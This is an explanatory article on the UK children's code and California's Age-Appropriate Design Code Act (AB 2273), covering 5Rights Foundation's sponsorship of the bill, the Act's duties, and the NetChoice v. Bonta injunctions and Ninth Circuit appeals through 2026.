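# 5Rights and US age-appropriate design codes: California's AB 2273, NetChoice v. Bonta and later state laws

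## How 5Rights brought a British children's code to California

An age-appropriate design code is a law, or a code of practice with legal force, that requires companies to build protections for under-18s into online services that children are likely to use. The United Kingdom's came into force in 2020. Two years later California passed the first in the United States, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (AB 2273, or the California Act). NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued within three months to stop it, and federal courts have blocked all or part of it since September 2023. Maryland, Vermont and other states have meanwhile written their own codes.

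The British charity 5Rights Foundation campaigned for both the UK code and the California Act. Its founder, Baroness Beeban Kidron, sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher, meaning she belongs to no party. 5Rights is small compared with the companies whose products it wants to change, with an income of about £1.8 million in the year to March 2025, according to NGO Explorer's *5rights Foundation*.

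### The UK code

While Parliament was considering the bill that became the Data Protection Act 2018, Kidron introduced an amendment that required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, to write a code for online services that children were likely to use. The amendment became section 123 of the Act. According to the ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023), the code came into force in September 2020 with a 12-month transition, and from September 2021 the regulator took it into account when judging whether a company had complied with data protection law.

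5Rights Foundation (2024) explains the code in a briefing written for California in February 2022, which became public two years later. The code's 15 standards call for, among other things, high privacy settings by default, geolocation switched off, limits on profiling, and no "nudge techniques" that coax children into giving up privacy. It defines a child as anyone under 18, following the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is greater. The reasoning is that the features 5Rights worries about, such as those that recommend harmful material or bring strangers into contact with children, run on children's data, so regulating the data also regulates the design. That link became a weakness in the American courts because many of the same features also deliver speech.

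Companies changed their products around the time the code took effect. YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and Google turned on its SafeSearch filter for them by default. TikTok stopped sending push notifications after 9pm to users aged 13 to 15, and after 10pm to those aged 16 and 17. TikTok and Instagram disabled direct messages between adults and children who did not follow them.

LSE's *Social media companies make significant child privacy and safety changes* (2024) reports 128 such changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, with a peak of 42 in 2021. The count comes from Digital Future for Children's *Impact of regulation on children’s digital lives* (2024). 5Rights is a partner in that research centre and Kidron co-signed the foreword, so the count is not independent of 5Rights. A separate report, Children and Screens' *UK Age Appropriate Design Code impact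 assessment*, documents 91 changes. The 2021 peak fits the code's start date, but the US Senate also held hearings on children's online safety in May and October that year, and the count can't show which pressure led to the changes.

Much less is known about whether children were better off. A tally of new settings does not measure whether teenagers slept more or whether fewer strangers contacted them. The ICO's own evaluation, eighteen months after the transition ended, described the evidence of impact as "emerging". In its follow-up report, *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026), the 5Rights Foundation acknowledged "significant questions" about how effective the existing frameworks are. In 2022, 5Rights could therefore show California that a code changes how companies behave, but not yet much about how those changes affected children.

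### Sponsoring AB 2273

Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland, and Jordan Cunningham, a Republican from San Luis Obispo County, introduced the bill in February 2022. Cottie Petrie-Norris, a Democrat, later joined them as an author. 5Rights was the bill's sponsor, which in Sacramento means the outside group that promotes a bill, not a legislator who carries it. By August the children's media group Common Sense appeared beside 5Rights as co-source.

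Kidron made the sponsor's case in a letter of 27 July 2022 to Senator Anthony Portantino, chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee (5Rights Foundation, 2022). She described a mental health crisis, citing emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts among girls aged 12 to 17 that were 50.6% higher in early 2021 than in the same weeks of 2019. She also cited 5Rights' own research that 75% of the top social media platforms used artificial intelligence to recommend children's profiles to strangers, and another group's testing, which found that 60% of school apps shared children's data with third parties. Food has nutrition labels and manufacturers test cribs and car seats, she wrote, while the technology children use daily has few safeguards or none. The letter contains little evidence linking the crisis to the products beyond a leaked internal survey on Instagram, which recorded how teenagers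 believed the app affected them. Its evidence that a code would help was again the list of product changes in Britain.

5Rights would not compromise on age or on the British model. American law treated people as children online only up to 13 or 16, which Kidron called inadequate because it left teenagers unprotected. 5Rights also said the bill "must stay as strong as, and aligned with," the British framework. It accepted the latest amendments, which spelled out what "likely to be accessed" meant, made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law, and left enforcement to the Attorney General alone. Kidron told the committee that she expected no significant new costs. The estimates that reached the Senate floor were $2.4 million in the first year for the state Department of Justice and $1.05 million for the California Privacy Protection Agency, with somewhat smaller sums in later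 years.

The claim that the bill still mirrored the UK code was slightly overstated. As introduced, the bill would have required companies to consider children's best interests and to put their privacy, safety and well-being ahead of commercial interests where the two conflicted. 5Rights counted this among the central demands of the British code. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology lobby group, objected that even parents in one household would disagree about what a child's best interests were. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022), agreed that the duty would be hard to apply, and Wicks moved it into the bill's statement of purpose, where it could guide courts but was not binding. The phrase "best interests" remained in the exceptions to several other rules.

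The letter is public because CapConn LLC, a Sacramento lobbying firm that trades as Capitol Connection, registered with the US Justice Department on 27 June 2024 as an agent of 5Rights under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That 1938 law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, which can be a private organisation, to disclose it. CapConn's *Registration Statement* (2024), number 7427, lists $50,000 that 5Rights paid in 2022 for consulting in support of AB 2273. In the exhibits, CapConn (2024) included a contract for May to September 2022 at $10,000 a month, and answered "no" to each question about whether a foreign government or party owned, directed, controlled or financed 5Rights. It described its lobbying for the bill as political activity under the law. It did not explain why it registered almost 21 months after the contract ended, although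 the form gives agents ten days to register.

CapConn also filed a log of its contacts, which shows how the sponsor defended the text. In July 2022 the firm joined talks about amendments that Google, Amazon, Meta, Snap, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce wanted. One entry from that summer records a call about the "need to protect the age coverage". In August CapConn sent out material on the risks to 16- and 17-year-olds and a chart comparing the bill with the UK code.

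Industry groups pushed hardest on the age limit. The news site CalMatters reported that they first asked for a limit of 13, as in federal law, and then for 16, a threshold in California privacy law, but failed both times. "You can't ask a 13-year-old to make adult decisions," Kidron said. A coalition that included the Entertainment Software Association also wanted the bill to cover only services "directed to children", the wording of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). With that wording and an age limit of 13, the bill would have covered much the same ground as COPPA, which protects children under 13 and, beyond services directed to them, applies only where a company actually knows it is collecting a child's data. Kidron had told legislators in April that the bill's broader wording was essential because it covered services that many children use but that weren't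 designed for them.

Some objections were harder to attribute to commercial interest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that the bill would push companies to check everyone's age and so collect more personal data from both adults and children. Altieri and Jiang (2022), in *California Age-Appropriate Design Code Aims to Address Growing Concern*, pointed out that the bill put all under-18s in a single group, whereas the UK code uses age ranges, and that a company might struggle to tell a service that attracts 17-year-olds from one that attracts only adults. The Chamber and TechNet also objected to transplanting the code at all. They wrote that in Britain the ICO gives detailed guidance and lets companies fix mistakes before it fines them, while California would turn what read like best practices into statute, under regulators who were quicker to penalise.

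The bill had many supporters, both inside and outside the industry. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022), listed the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch, the California Federation of Teachers, the gaming platform Roblox and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would soon defend the law in court. Omidyar Network (2022), a philanthropic organisation, wrote that it and its partner Reset had supported the coalition, in which 5Rights worked with Accountable Tech, LogOff, ParentsTogether Action and SumOfUs. Young people fronted a campaign called Design It For Us.

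The Assembly passed the bill 72–0 on 26 May 2022. The Senate passed it on 29 August, and the Assembly approved the final text the next day. 5Rights counted more than a hundred votes in favour across the two houses and none against. That is correct for the floor votes, but the Senate Judiciary Committee had voted 9–1. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 15 September. In his office's statement, *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children's Online Data and Privacy*, he thanked Wicks, Cunningham "and the tech industry for pushing these protections".

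### What the Act required

This description covers the 2022 text, most of which was to apply from 1 July 2024. In September 2026 California enacted AB 2246, which repeals that text and replaces it with a revised version (LegiScan, *CA AB2246*, 2026).

The Act covered for-profit businesses that met certain thresholds, such as having more than $25 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers, and offered a service, product or feature "likely to be accessed by children". It listed six indicators for judging that likelihood, including audience data and the presence of cartoons. It did not cover charities or public bodies.

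Before launching anything new that children were likely to use, a business had to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written report on the risks its handling of data posed to children. The Act listed eight matters to consider in the report. The business then had to draw up a timed plan to reduce or remove the risks before any child used the service, and give its reports to the Attorney General on request.

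A company also had to either estimate the age of its young users, with a degree of certainty that matched the risks of its data practices, or give every user the protections meant for children. Age estimation does not have to involve identity documents.

Businesses had to give children default settings with a high level of privacy unless they could show a compelling reason that a different setting was in children's best interests. They had to write privacy notices and terms in language suited to the likely age of the readers, and show children an obvious signal whenever a parent or anyone else was tracking them. They also had to provide tools for reporting concerns and enforce their own published policies and community standards, and this enforcement requirement later caused trouble.

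The law also barred a business from using a child's personal information in a way it knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The business could not collect or keep data that the service did not need, or reuse data for a new purpose, unless it could show a compelling reason in children's best interests. It could not collect precise location by default unless the service strictly needed it, and it had to show the child a sign for as long as collection lasted. It also could not use dark patterns, meaning interfaces that substantially impair a person's ability to choose freely, to steer children into giving up data or privacy or into harming themselves.

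The Act regulated automated systems through its rule on profiling and through the DPIA. It did not ban recommendation algorithms, but it required companies to justify using them. The Act defined profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal information" that evaluates aspects of a person, including their interests, behaviour and location. On its face, this includes a feed that ranks videos by what a 14-year-old has already watched. Companies could not profile children by default unless they had appropriate safeguards and could show either that the service the child was using needed profiling or that there was a compelling reason it served children's best interests. The DPIA had to address whether a product's algorithms or targeted advertising could harm children.

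Only the Attorney General could enforce any of this. The maximum penalty was $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so the total grew with the audience:

| Children affected | Negligent ($2,500 each) | Intentional ($7,500 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 10,000 | $25 million | $75 million |

British fines depend on a company's turnover, while fines under AB 2273 depended on how many children the company reached. The Attorney General had to give businesses that substantially complied with the assessment duties 90 days' notice to fix a violation before suing.

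### NetChoice's lawsuit

NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued Bonta in the federal district court in San Jose on 14 December 2022. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) calls the Act a restriction on speech presented as a privacy law. It argues that the Act would make companies "roving censors" that must decide what might harm a minor and remove or bury it, or face ruinous penalties if the state disagreed. NetChoice said the penalties for negligent errors alone could exceed $20 billion, which implies eight million affected children at $2,500 each. It chose examples that made "harm" seem to have no limits, asking whether a news site would have to document that photographs of the war in Ukraine could make teenagers anxious, or a streaming service that the next cartoon might keep a child from homework.

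The complaint made six claims:

- The Act violated the First Amendment, and California's own guarantee of free speech, by restricting what companies publish and compelling them to speak.
- It violated the Fourth Amendment, because the Attorney General could demand a company's DPIAs without first giving it a hearing before a neutral decision-maker.
- It was too vague.
- It burdened interstate commerce and controlled conduct outside California.
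- COPPA overrode it, since that law bars states from imposing inconsistent liability for the children's data practices it governs.
- So did Section 230, the federal law that protects online services in hosting and moderating what users post.

In February 2023 NetChoice asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while a case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out the four-part test in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). The challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. On appeal the dispute was over the first part. A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about who will win, so a later judgment can go the other way.

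NetChoice chose a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written, rather than an as-applied challenge, which attacks only its use against particular parties. Facial challenges are hard to win. In speech cases, the court must first determine everything the law covers, then decide whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A challenger that shows only that a law is unconstitutional for social media may therefore fail if the law also governs other activities, such as ticket sales.

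How closely a court examines a law that burdens speech depends on the kind of law. Laws that regulate speech based on its subject usually face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most do not survive. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech among other things, requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The opening dispute over whether the Act regulates data or content matters because it affects which standard applies.

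A law can also be unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Courts are especially wary of vague laws that affect speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden also avoid saying things that are allowed. NetChoice pointed to terms the Act didn't define, including "material detriment", "well-being" and "best interests".

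NetChoice's complaint did not challenge the Act's limits on precise location, the signal that alerts children when someone is tracking them, or the ban on reusing data from age checks. NetChoice still asked the court to block the entire Act. Whether it could get that depended on severability, meaning whether the rest of a law can stand once a court has struck out part of it. The Act was hard to sever because a company had a right to 90 days' notice under any of its rules only if it had complied with the DPIA duties.

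## The duty to assess and reduce risks to children

The central duty in the California Act was to complete data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), in which a company had to write down what it thought might harm a child and what it would do about it. Much of NetChoice v. Bonta has been about whether a state may require this. Courts have blocked the duty continuously since September 2023.

### What companies had to do

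A business had to complete a report before launching a new service. The California Legislature's *Cal. Civil Code § 1798.99.33* (2022) set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for services already on the market. The business then had to review each report every two years and keep it for as long as children were likely to use the service.

Under the statutory text in Eduverse's *CAADCA duties (litigation-frozen)*, each report had to identify what the service was for, how it used children's personal information, and any risks of "material detriment" to children that arose from the company's "data management practices". It also had to address eight questions, where they applied. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) lists them:

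- Could the design harm children, including by exposing them to harmful or potentially harmful content?
- Could the design lead to harmful contacts reaching or targeting children?
- Could the design let children witness, take part in or be subject to harmful conduct?
- Could the design allow a harmful contact to exploit children?
- Could the service's algorithms harm children?
- Could its targeted advertising harm children?
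- Does it use features that increase or extend children's use, such as autoplay, notifications or rewards for time spent, and how?
- Does it collect or process children's sensitive personal information, and how and why?

The timed plan had to address every risk the report identified. The business had to give the Attorney General a list of its reports within three business days of a written request and the reports themselves within five, according to the text reprinted in the California Legislature's *CA AB1194*, a bill from the following session. The reports were confidential, and the public could not obtain them under the state's public records law.

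If a company wanted to add autoplay to a video app, the Act would have required it, before launch, to record that the feature keeps children watching, consider whether the next video might be harmful, and set dates for dealing with any risks it found, perhaps by switching autoplay off for under-18s. The same report would have covered both the app's design and the content of its videos.

### The 2023 injunction

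Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the entire Act on 18 September 2023, more than nine months before most of it was due to apply. Her reasons are in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023).

California argued that the Act regulated conduct, namely what companies do with children's data. A company could still show a child anything it liked, the state said, as long as it did not use the child's data to do so. Freeman disagreed, relying mainly on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records, which drug companies used to target their marketing. The Court treated limits on the "availability and use" of information by certain speakers, for certain purposes, as limits on speech. Freeman thought the Act's data rules imposed similar limits, and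 it troubled her that they applied to some for-profit companies but not to governments or charities. The state replied that *Sorrell* gave nobody a right to collect data. She accepted that, but said that whether a law restricting data regulates speech was a separate question.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman relied less on *Sorrell* when analyzing the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). She wrote that a company assessing how its business might harm children has to express "its ideas and analysis about likely harm", and that the state was requiring companies to express them.

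NetChoice argued for strict scrutiny. The state said that any speech involved was at most commercial, since companies use it to attract customers and earn revenue. Freeman found too little in the record to settle the point. She called NetChoice's argument "fairly conclusory" and thought some of the rules, such as those against selling data, might well affect only commercial speech. She assumed that the less demanding standard, intermediate scrutiny, applied because she thought the Act failed even that.

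NetChoice conceded that children's well-being was a compelling interest in the abstract but said California had identified no concrete harm. Freeman found that the state had shown a substantial interest, citing a declaration by Dr Radesky, one of its experts, that privacy settings often let unwanted contacts reach children and that profiling exposed them to advertisements for extreme dieting.

The Act failed on fit, meaning whether each rule would reduce the harm without restricting too much speech. Radesky had said that companies usually remove dangerous features only after someone is hurt, citing a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which the company dropped after it was linked to reckless driving by teenagers. Freeman agreed that this was a problem but did not think the DPIA would solve it. She said the report covered risks from data practices, whereas Radesky blamed product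 design. A company also had to write a plan but did not have to follow it. Freeman's point about design is hard to reconcile with the Act's list of eight questions, four of which are about how a product's design could affect children.

She went through the other nine challenged rules in the same way:

| Rule | Why Freeman found a poor fit |
|---|---|
| Estimate children's ages, or protect all users as children | Estimation could mean face scans and more data collection; protecting everyone could limit adults to what suits children |
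| High privacy by default | Unclear whether it covered only children's accounts or every child who visited a site |
| Policies in language suited to children | No evidence that simpler wording would reduce harm to minors |
| Enforce published policies | No causal link to harm; interferes with a platform's choices about individual posts |
| No materially detrimental use of children's data | No definition of detriment, which differs between an infant and a 17-year-old |
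| No profiling by default | Also stops useful targeting, such as health information for LGBTQ or pregnant teenagers |
| No unnecessary collection, sale or retention of data | Restricts harmless and helpful content along with the harmful |
| No reuse of data for new purposes | No evidence that reuse itself harms children |
| No dark patterns | Most of the state's examples had no proven link to harm |

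Freeman was stricter with the state's evidence than with NetChoice's, partly because the state had to prove the fit. On policy language, she noted that the research cited by Dr Egelman, another state expert, did not appear to have studied minors. On dark patterns, she set aside a federal case involving a $245 million penalty against a game developer because California had never presented the Act as a remedy for financial harm. Yet for three of the rules (default privacy, detrimental use and dark patterns), she relied on a prediction by two opponents of the law, the New York Times Company and the Student Press Law Center. They wrote in a legal brief, not sworn testimony, that it was "almost certain" that news organisations and others would try to keep under-18s out.

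NetChoice had left several rules unchallenged, but Freeman blocked those as well. The Act had no severability clause, and in California such a clause normally favours keeping the valid part of a law. Freeman considered the link between the DPIA duty and the notice period decisive, because without the duty nobody could tell which companies were entitled to notice. She added that most of the Act depended on age estimation, and that severing the invalid parts would leave only four usable rules, on tracking signals, tools for exercising privacy rights and the collection of precise location.

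She did not decide whether the Act was vague or burdened interstate commerce. She initially thought that neither COPPA nor Section 230 would justify an injunction. State laws may add to COPPA as long as they do not contradict or obstruct it, and whether Section 230 applied would depend on what a particular company had done.

### Moody v. NetChoice and the appeal

California appealed. In July 2024, before the appeal was argued, the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* changed how courts had to approach the case. *Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate content. The lower courts had concentrated on a few uses of those laws without asking what else the laws covered. The Supreme Court held that in a facial challenge under the First Amendment, courts must establish everything the law governs and then weigh its unconstitutional applications against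 the rest.

This was a problem for Freeman's order, which had looked mostly at social media and publishers. A ban on dark patterns might apply to an online shoe shop's checkout page as well as a video feed, and she had not taken such retailers into account.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal that month and ruled on 16 August. Judge Milan D. Smith Jr., who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that nobody in the case had paid much attention to the requirements for a facial challenge. He thought this made no difference for the DPIA, because the duty raised the same issue for every company. Even if the maker of an arithmetic game decided that its product exposed children to nothing harmful and left that question out of its report, it would still have had to consider the question first. The court could therefore judge the duty without speculating about hypothetical cases.

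One of the panel's two reasons for treating the duty as a regulation of speech was that it compelled companies to give an opinion on potential harm to children. California described the DPIA reports as incidental to data protection, and as an incentive, since companies that completed them gained the right to fix violations without penalty. The panel answered that the reporting requirement's main effect was to compel speech, and that a state can't shield such a rule from a First Amendment challenge by passing it alongside rules unrelated to speech.

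The other reason was that the duty "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". The panel compared it to a Dallas law at issue in a 1968 Supreme Court case, which made cinemas tell the city whether films were suitable for children. California objected that the clause on reducing risks did not mention content. But that clause covered the risks identified through the eight questions, and several of those questions were about content or, in the panel's view, proxies for it.

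The state gave the example of a pupil who researches eating disorders for a school project. The service, which profiles its users, then shows the pupil more material on the subject. At oral argument, the state suggested that a company could assess the risk to the pupil without deciding which material was harmful. The panel thought this impossible. The additional material might be a guide to recovery or a post that praises starvation, and a company has to tell them apart before it can say whether the pupil is at risk. The panel also said that a company could not reduce the risk without identifying what to block.

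The example supports the finding of compelled opinion better than the finding of censorship. A company could reduce the risk without judging or blocking any page if it stopped using pupils' search histories to choose what they see next. That was close to what the state said it wanted. But the Act did not limit companies to such fixes, and a company worried about penalties for each affected child might well have found it safer to remove the material.

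The panel also read the timed plan differently from Freeman, though California lost under both readings. Freeman had held that companies could ignore their plans, so the duty would achieve too little. The panel held that the Act "unquestionably requires a covered business to mitigate that risk", which made the duty a form of censorship. The wording supports either reading. The Act says a company must "create" a plan and does not expressly require the company to carry it out, but it defines a DPIA as a survey to "assess and mitigate" risks.

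The panel held that strict scrutiny applied, whereas Freeman had only assumed intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the reports were not advertisements, that companies had no clear economic reason to write them, and that they dealt with controversial matters, including harm from what other people post. Even if California had a compelling interest in keeping unwanted self-harm videos away from children, it had to use the least restrictive means. The panel named three alternatives: incentives for companies to offer voluntary content filters or application blockers, education for children and parents about those tools, and enforcement of existing criminal laws. It cited no evidence that these would work as well, although under strict scrutiny the state had to show that they would not. A filter may block a self-harm video, but it does little to stop a service from recommending a child's profile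 to strangers, one of the problems 5Rights had raised with legislators.

The panel also suggested an alternative closer to the Act, in which California could have required disclosures about data practices and product designs defined without reference to harmful content.

### What stayed blocked and what went back

The injunction remained in place for the DPIA reports and the timed plan. It also still covered the provisions that made no grammatical sense without them: the Attorney General's right to a list and copies of the reports, the July 2024 deadline for existing services, a subsection with further rules on the reports, and the 90-day notice-and-cure period.

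The panel lifted the injunction on all nine rules in the table above and sent them back to Freeman, because most did not necessarily affect speech in all or even most of their applications. It was unclear, for instance, whether a dark pattern is protected speech. The rule on child-friendly policies did compel speech every time it applied, but much of that speech might be factual and uncontroversial, which would make the rule easier to defend. The panel's ruling did not establish that the nine rules were constitutional. Freeman blocked them again after further argument, and in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed her in part.

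The panel also sent the rules that NetChoice had not challenged back to the district court. It saw no reason why a working group on children's data, which the Act created to advise the legislature, could not operate without DPIAs. It considered the effect of losing the cure period a much closer question than Freeman had, and did not decide it.

### Whether risk assessments compel speech

On appeal, twenty other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting California, including Florida, whose own law was before the Supreme Court in *Moody*. The American Academy of Pediatrics and Elizabeth Denham, who was the UK's Information Commissioner when her office wrote the British code, also filed in support. California and its supporters gave two main answers to the claim of compelled speech.

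One of California's arguments was that only the Attorney General would read the reports. The panel replied that the First Amendment can apply even when a person has to speak only to the government, citing a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against California over the disclosure of charities' donors. The panel accepted that confidentiality made the duty less burdensome, but confidentiality also meant that the public would learn nothing from the reports about how companies use children's data.

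The other argument was that DPIAs are ordinary. The Institute for Law, Innovation and Technology told the court that companies write them all the time, and that a ruling against this requirement would threaten a similar one in California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The panel called the two "vastly different in kind". It compared the DPIA with a regulation under which very large data businesses publish figures, such as how many people asked them to delete information. Those figures are easy to distinguish from a DPIA because they contain no opinion. The privacy law also directs regulators to require assessments of risks to privacy and security, which are closer to the DPIA because they call for judgment. The panel discussed such rules only briefly, saying that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" might not be a problem, but that here the risk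 was that children would see disfavoured speech.

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states more freedom to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The computer and communications trade association CCIA (2023) argued in the district court that the DPIA did not qualify. The panel agreed, reasoning that a company's view of how its service might expose children to harm is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

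The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took the objection further in a brief that the panel quoted, saying that companies would have to consider whether material might cause a minor "grief, sorrow, pain, hurt, distress, or affliction". This would include reporting on war and school shootings, online mental health communities, and a teenager's own posts about a breakup or a college rejection. The ACLU read the Act's phrase "material detriment" broadly, but a cautious company would have had reason to do the same, because the Act never defined the phrase and covered content that was only "potentially harmful".

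The law professor Eric Goldman, who had filed a brief against the Act, calls such assessments "implicit censorship" in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*. He argues that the state can use a company's report against it whatever the report says. If the company records a risk, enforcers can say that it knew and did too little, and if it misses one, they can say that it did the assessment badly. The safe course, in his account, is to remove anything doubtful. Goldman expects the ruling to endanger other laws that make publishers assess risk, and he named SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that was then before the legislature. The panel's reasoning depends on questions about harmful content, so it does not reach that far by itself, and the panel expressly rejected the idea that other DPIA laws were necessarily at risk.

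Goldman also thinks the panel was too lenient in places. He disputes that company policies are uncontroversial and says the judges barely acknowledged that a business can't treat children differently until it knows which users are children.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief supporting the law, argues in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC but Leaves the Rest* (2024) that the panel applied *Moody* properly to every part of the Act except the DPIA. EPIC says that only one of the eight DPIA questions was about content, and that the panel should have weighed it against the seven that were "unquestionably content-neutral". The panel, however, classified five of the eight as concerning content, including both questions about harmful contacts and the one about targeted advertising. It classified only two, on engagement features and sensitive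 data, as concerning design and data, and put the question about algorithms in neither group.

EPIC is more persuasive about contacts than about the overall count. An adult who messages a child to arrange a meeting is a danger whatever ideas the messages express, and the panel never explained why a question about such contacts was a proxy for content. The question about harmful conduct is harder to separate from what children see on a screen, because it covers what they might "witness". The two sides also disagree about what counts as one application of the law. The panel assumed it was the whole report, so every report raised the same problem because each included a question about content. If each question counts separately, much of the duty might have survived.

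In a footnote, the panel declined to decide whether California could require a shorter DPIA limited to those two questions about engagement features and sensitive data. EPIC took this to mean that future DPIA requirements covering addictive design, privacy violations and the matching of children with adults would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. The footnote supports this reading for the first two topics but does not mention contact with adults, which the panel had counted among the content-related risks.

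Legislators in Maryland and elsewhere have since tried to redraft the duty, but California dropped it. AB 2246, as published by CalMatters (2026), does not require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It instead requires "reasonable steps" to prevent listed harms, including severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm. It also states that companies have no duty to monitor, screen or remove what other people post.

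## Who is covered, age estimation, and limits on data use and design

After the August 2024 ruling, California could have enforced most of the Act but never did. NetChoice amended its complaint that October and asked for a new injunction a day later. California agreed not to enforce the Act until 5 April 2025 while Judge Freeman considered the request. On 13 March she blocked the entire Act again, for reasons set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

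### The second injunction

NetChoice had previously challenged individual rules, but now it also challenged the coverage definition, the part of the Act that determines which businesses must obey it. NetChoice argued that a business can't tell whether children are likely to use its service without examining what it publishes. On that view, the definition is "content-based", meaning that it singles out speech for its subject, and the Act faces strict scrutiny. Because every rule depends on the definition, a defect in it would make them all defective, and NetChoice would not have to challenge each one separately.

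Freeman agreed that applying the definition "unavoidably requires an evaluation of content". California cited *City of Austin* (2022), in which the Supreme Court treated a billboard rule as content-neutral even though officials had to read a sign to know whether it advertised something on the premises. Freeman replied that the sign's message mattered only for determining location, whereas the Act singled out a subject. She followed rulings against social media laws in Utah, Mississippi and Ohio, but said she disagreed with the Ohio court's view that covering websites aimed at children did not by itself make a law content-based.

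California argued that strict scrutiny did not apply and did not try to show that the Act could pass it. According to Freeman, the state also failed to identify any application of the Act that did not involve speech. The state's expert, Dr Radesky, described sleep loss, bullying and sexual exploitation, while NetChoice's expert, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, said there was no evidence that online media cause mental health problems. Freeman treated the conflicting testimony as a failure of proof by the state.

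Iorio (2025) objected in *Judge in California Age-Appropriate Design Code Case Gets the First Amendment Wrong* that this reasoning would cast doubt on every law that gives children special protection online, including COPPA. The objection is serious because California's definition borrows one of its tests from COPPA.

Freeman also ruled separately on seven rules, in case *Moody* did not allow the shortcut. NetChoice had dropped its separate challenges to the rules on default privacy and child-friendly language. She found that the age-estimation rule probably violated the First Amendment but was clear enough. She found the four limits on data use and the ban on dark patterns too vague, but said NetChoice had not shown that they violated the First Amendment. NetChoice had asked her to block the data rules only where companies use data to "publish content", without explaining whether that meant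 users' posts, a company's own articles or the layout of a page.

The duty to enforce published policies failed on both grounds. Reddit bans attacks on "marginalized or vulnerable groups" and the New York Times asks commenters for "respectful language". Freeman thought the state could read such phrases differently from the companies that wrote them, and penalise them based on its own reading.

### Which businesses the Act covers

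California appealed in April 2025. The same three judges who had decided the first appeal ruled on 12 March 2026, and Judge Smith again wrote the opinion. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument about the coverage definition, which lists six indicators that children are likely to use a service:

- COPPA would class the service as "directed to children".
- Reliable audience evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
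- It carries advertisements marketed to children.
- It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a service that many children routinely use.
- Its design has elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities.
- The company's own research shows that children are a significant part of the audience.

The panel held that any one indicator is enough. The indicator for similar services refers only to the one on audience evidence, which would make no sense if a service had to meet several. If a company had to meet both audience indicators, it could avoid coverage by disputing outside figures, even if it had its own proof of child users. NetChoice had read the list the same way in its brief.

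This reading defeated NetChoice's theory, because the Act covers a company with enough children in its audience whatever it publishes. California now had examples, including the ride services Lyft and Waymo, the ticket sellers StubHub and Ticketmaster, and the payment apps PayPal and Venmo. The panel accepted that the indicators on advertising and cartoons might require looking at content. It decided only that the definition does not raise the same problem for every business, and left open whether any of the six indicators targets speech.

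The examples are limited evidence of which services the Act covers, because California had said that children "are capable of using" them, which is not the test, and the panel admitted that few children might routinely do so. But under *Moody* the gap in the evidence counted against NetChoice. Its evidence was mainly about companies that publish or host content, such as IMDb, Goodreads and social media platforms. NetChoice had not shown which other services the Act reaches, how they work, or whether the Act burdens their speech.

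The panel relied heavily on an earlier case about SB 976, a California law that bars social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block parts of that law. NetChoice had argued that SB 976 was content-based because it focused on social media. The judges disagreed because the law applied to personalised feeds whether or not they carried social posts. They also said NetChoice had to survey the many other services the law might affect, though they conceded that this might be "unrealistic".

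The 2026 panel repeated that demand, which favors broad laws because the more kinds of business a law covers, the harder it is for a challenger to catalogue them. A challenger can avoid the problem if a rule affects every company's speech in the same way, as the panel had found with the DPIA. A challenger can also bring an as-applied challenge, which the panel said NetChoice could have done for some of its members. NetChoice had pleaded such claims but gave them only one sentence in its motion, and Freeman rejected them because NetChoice had not shown a genuine threat of enforcement.

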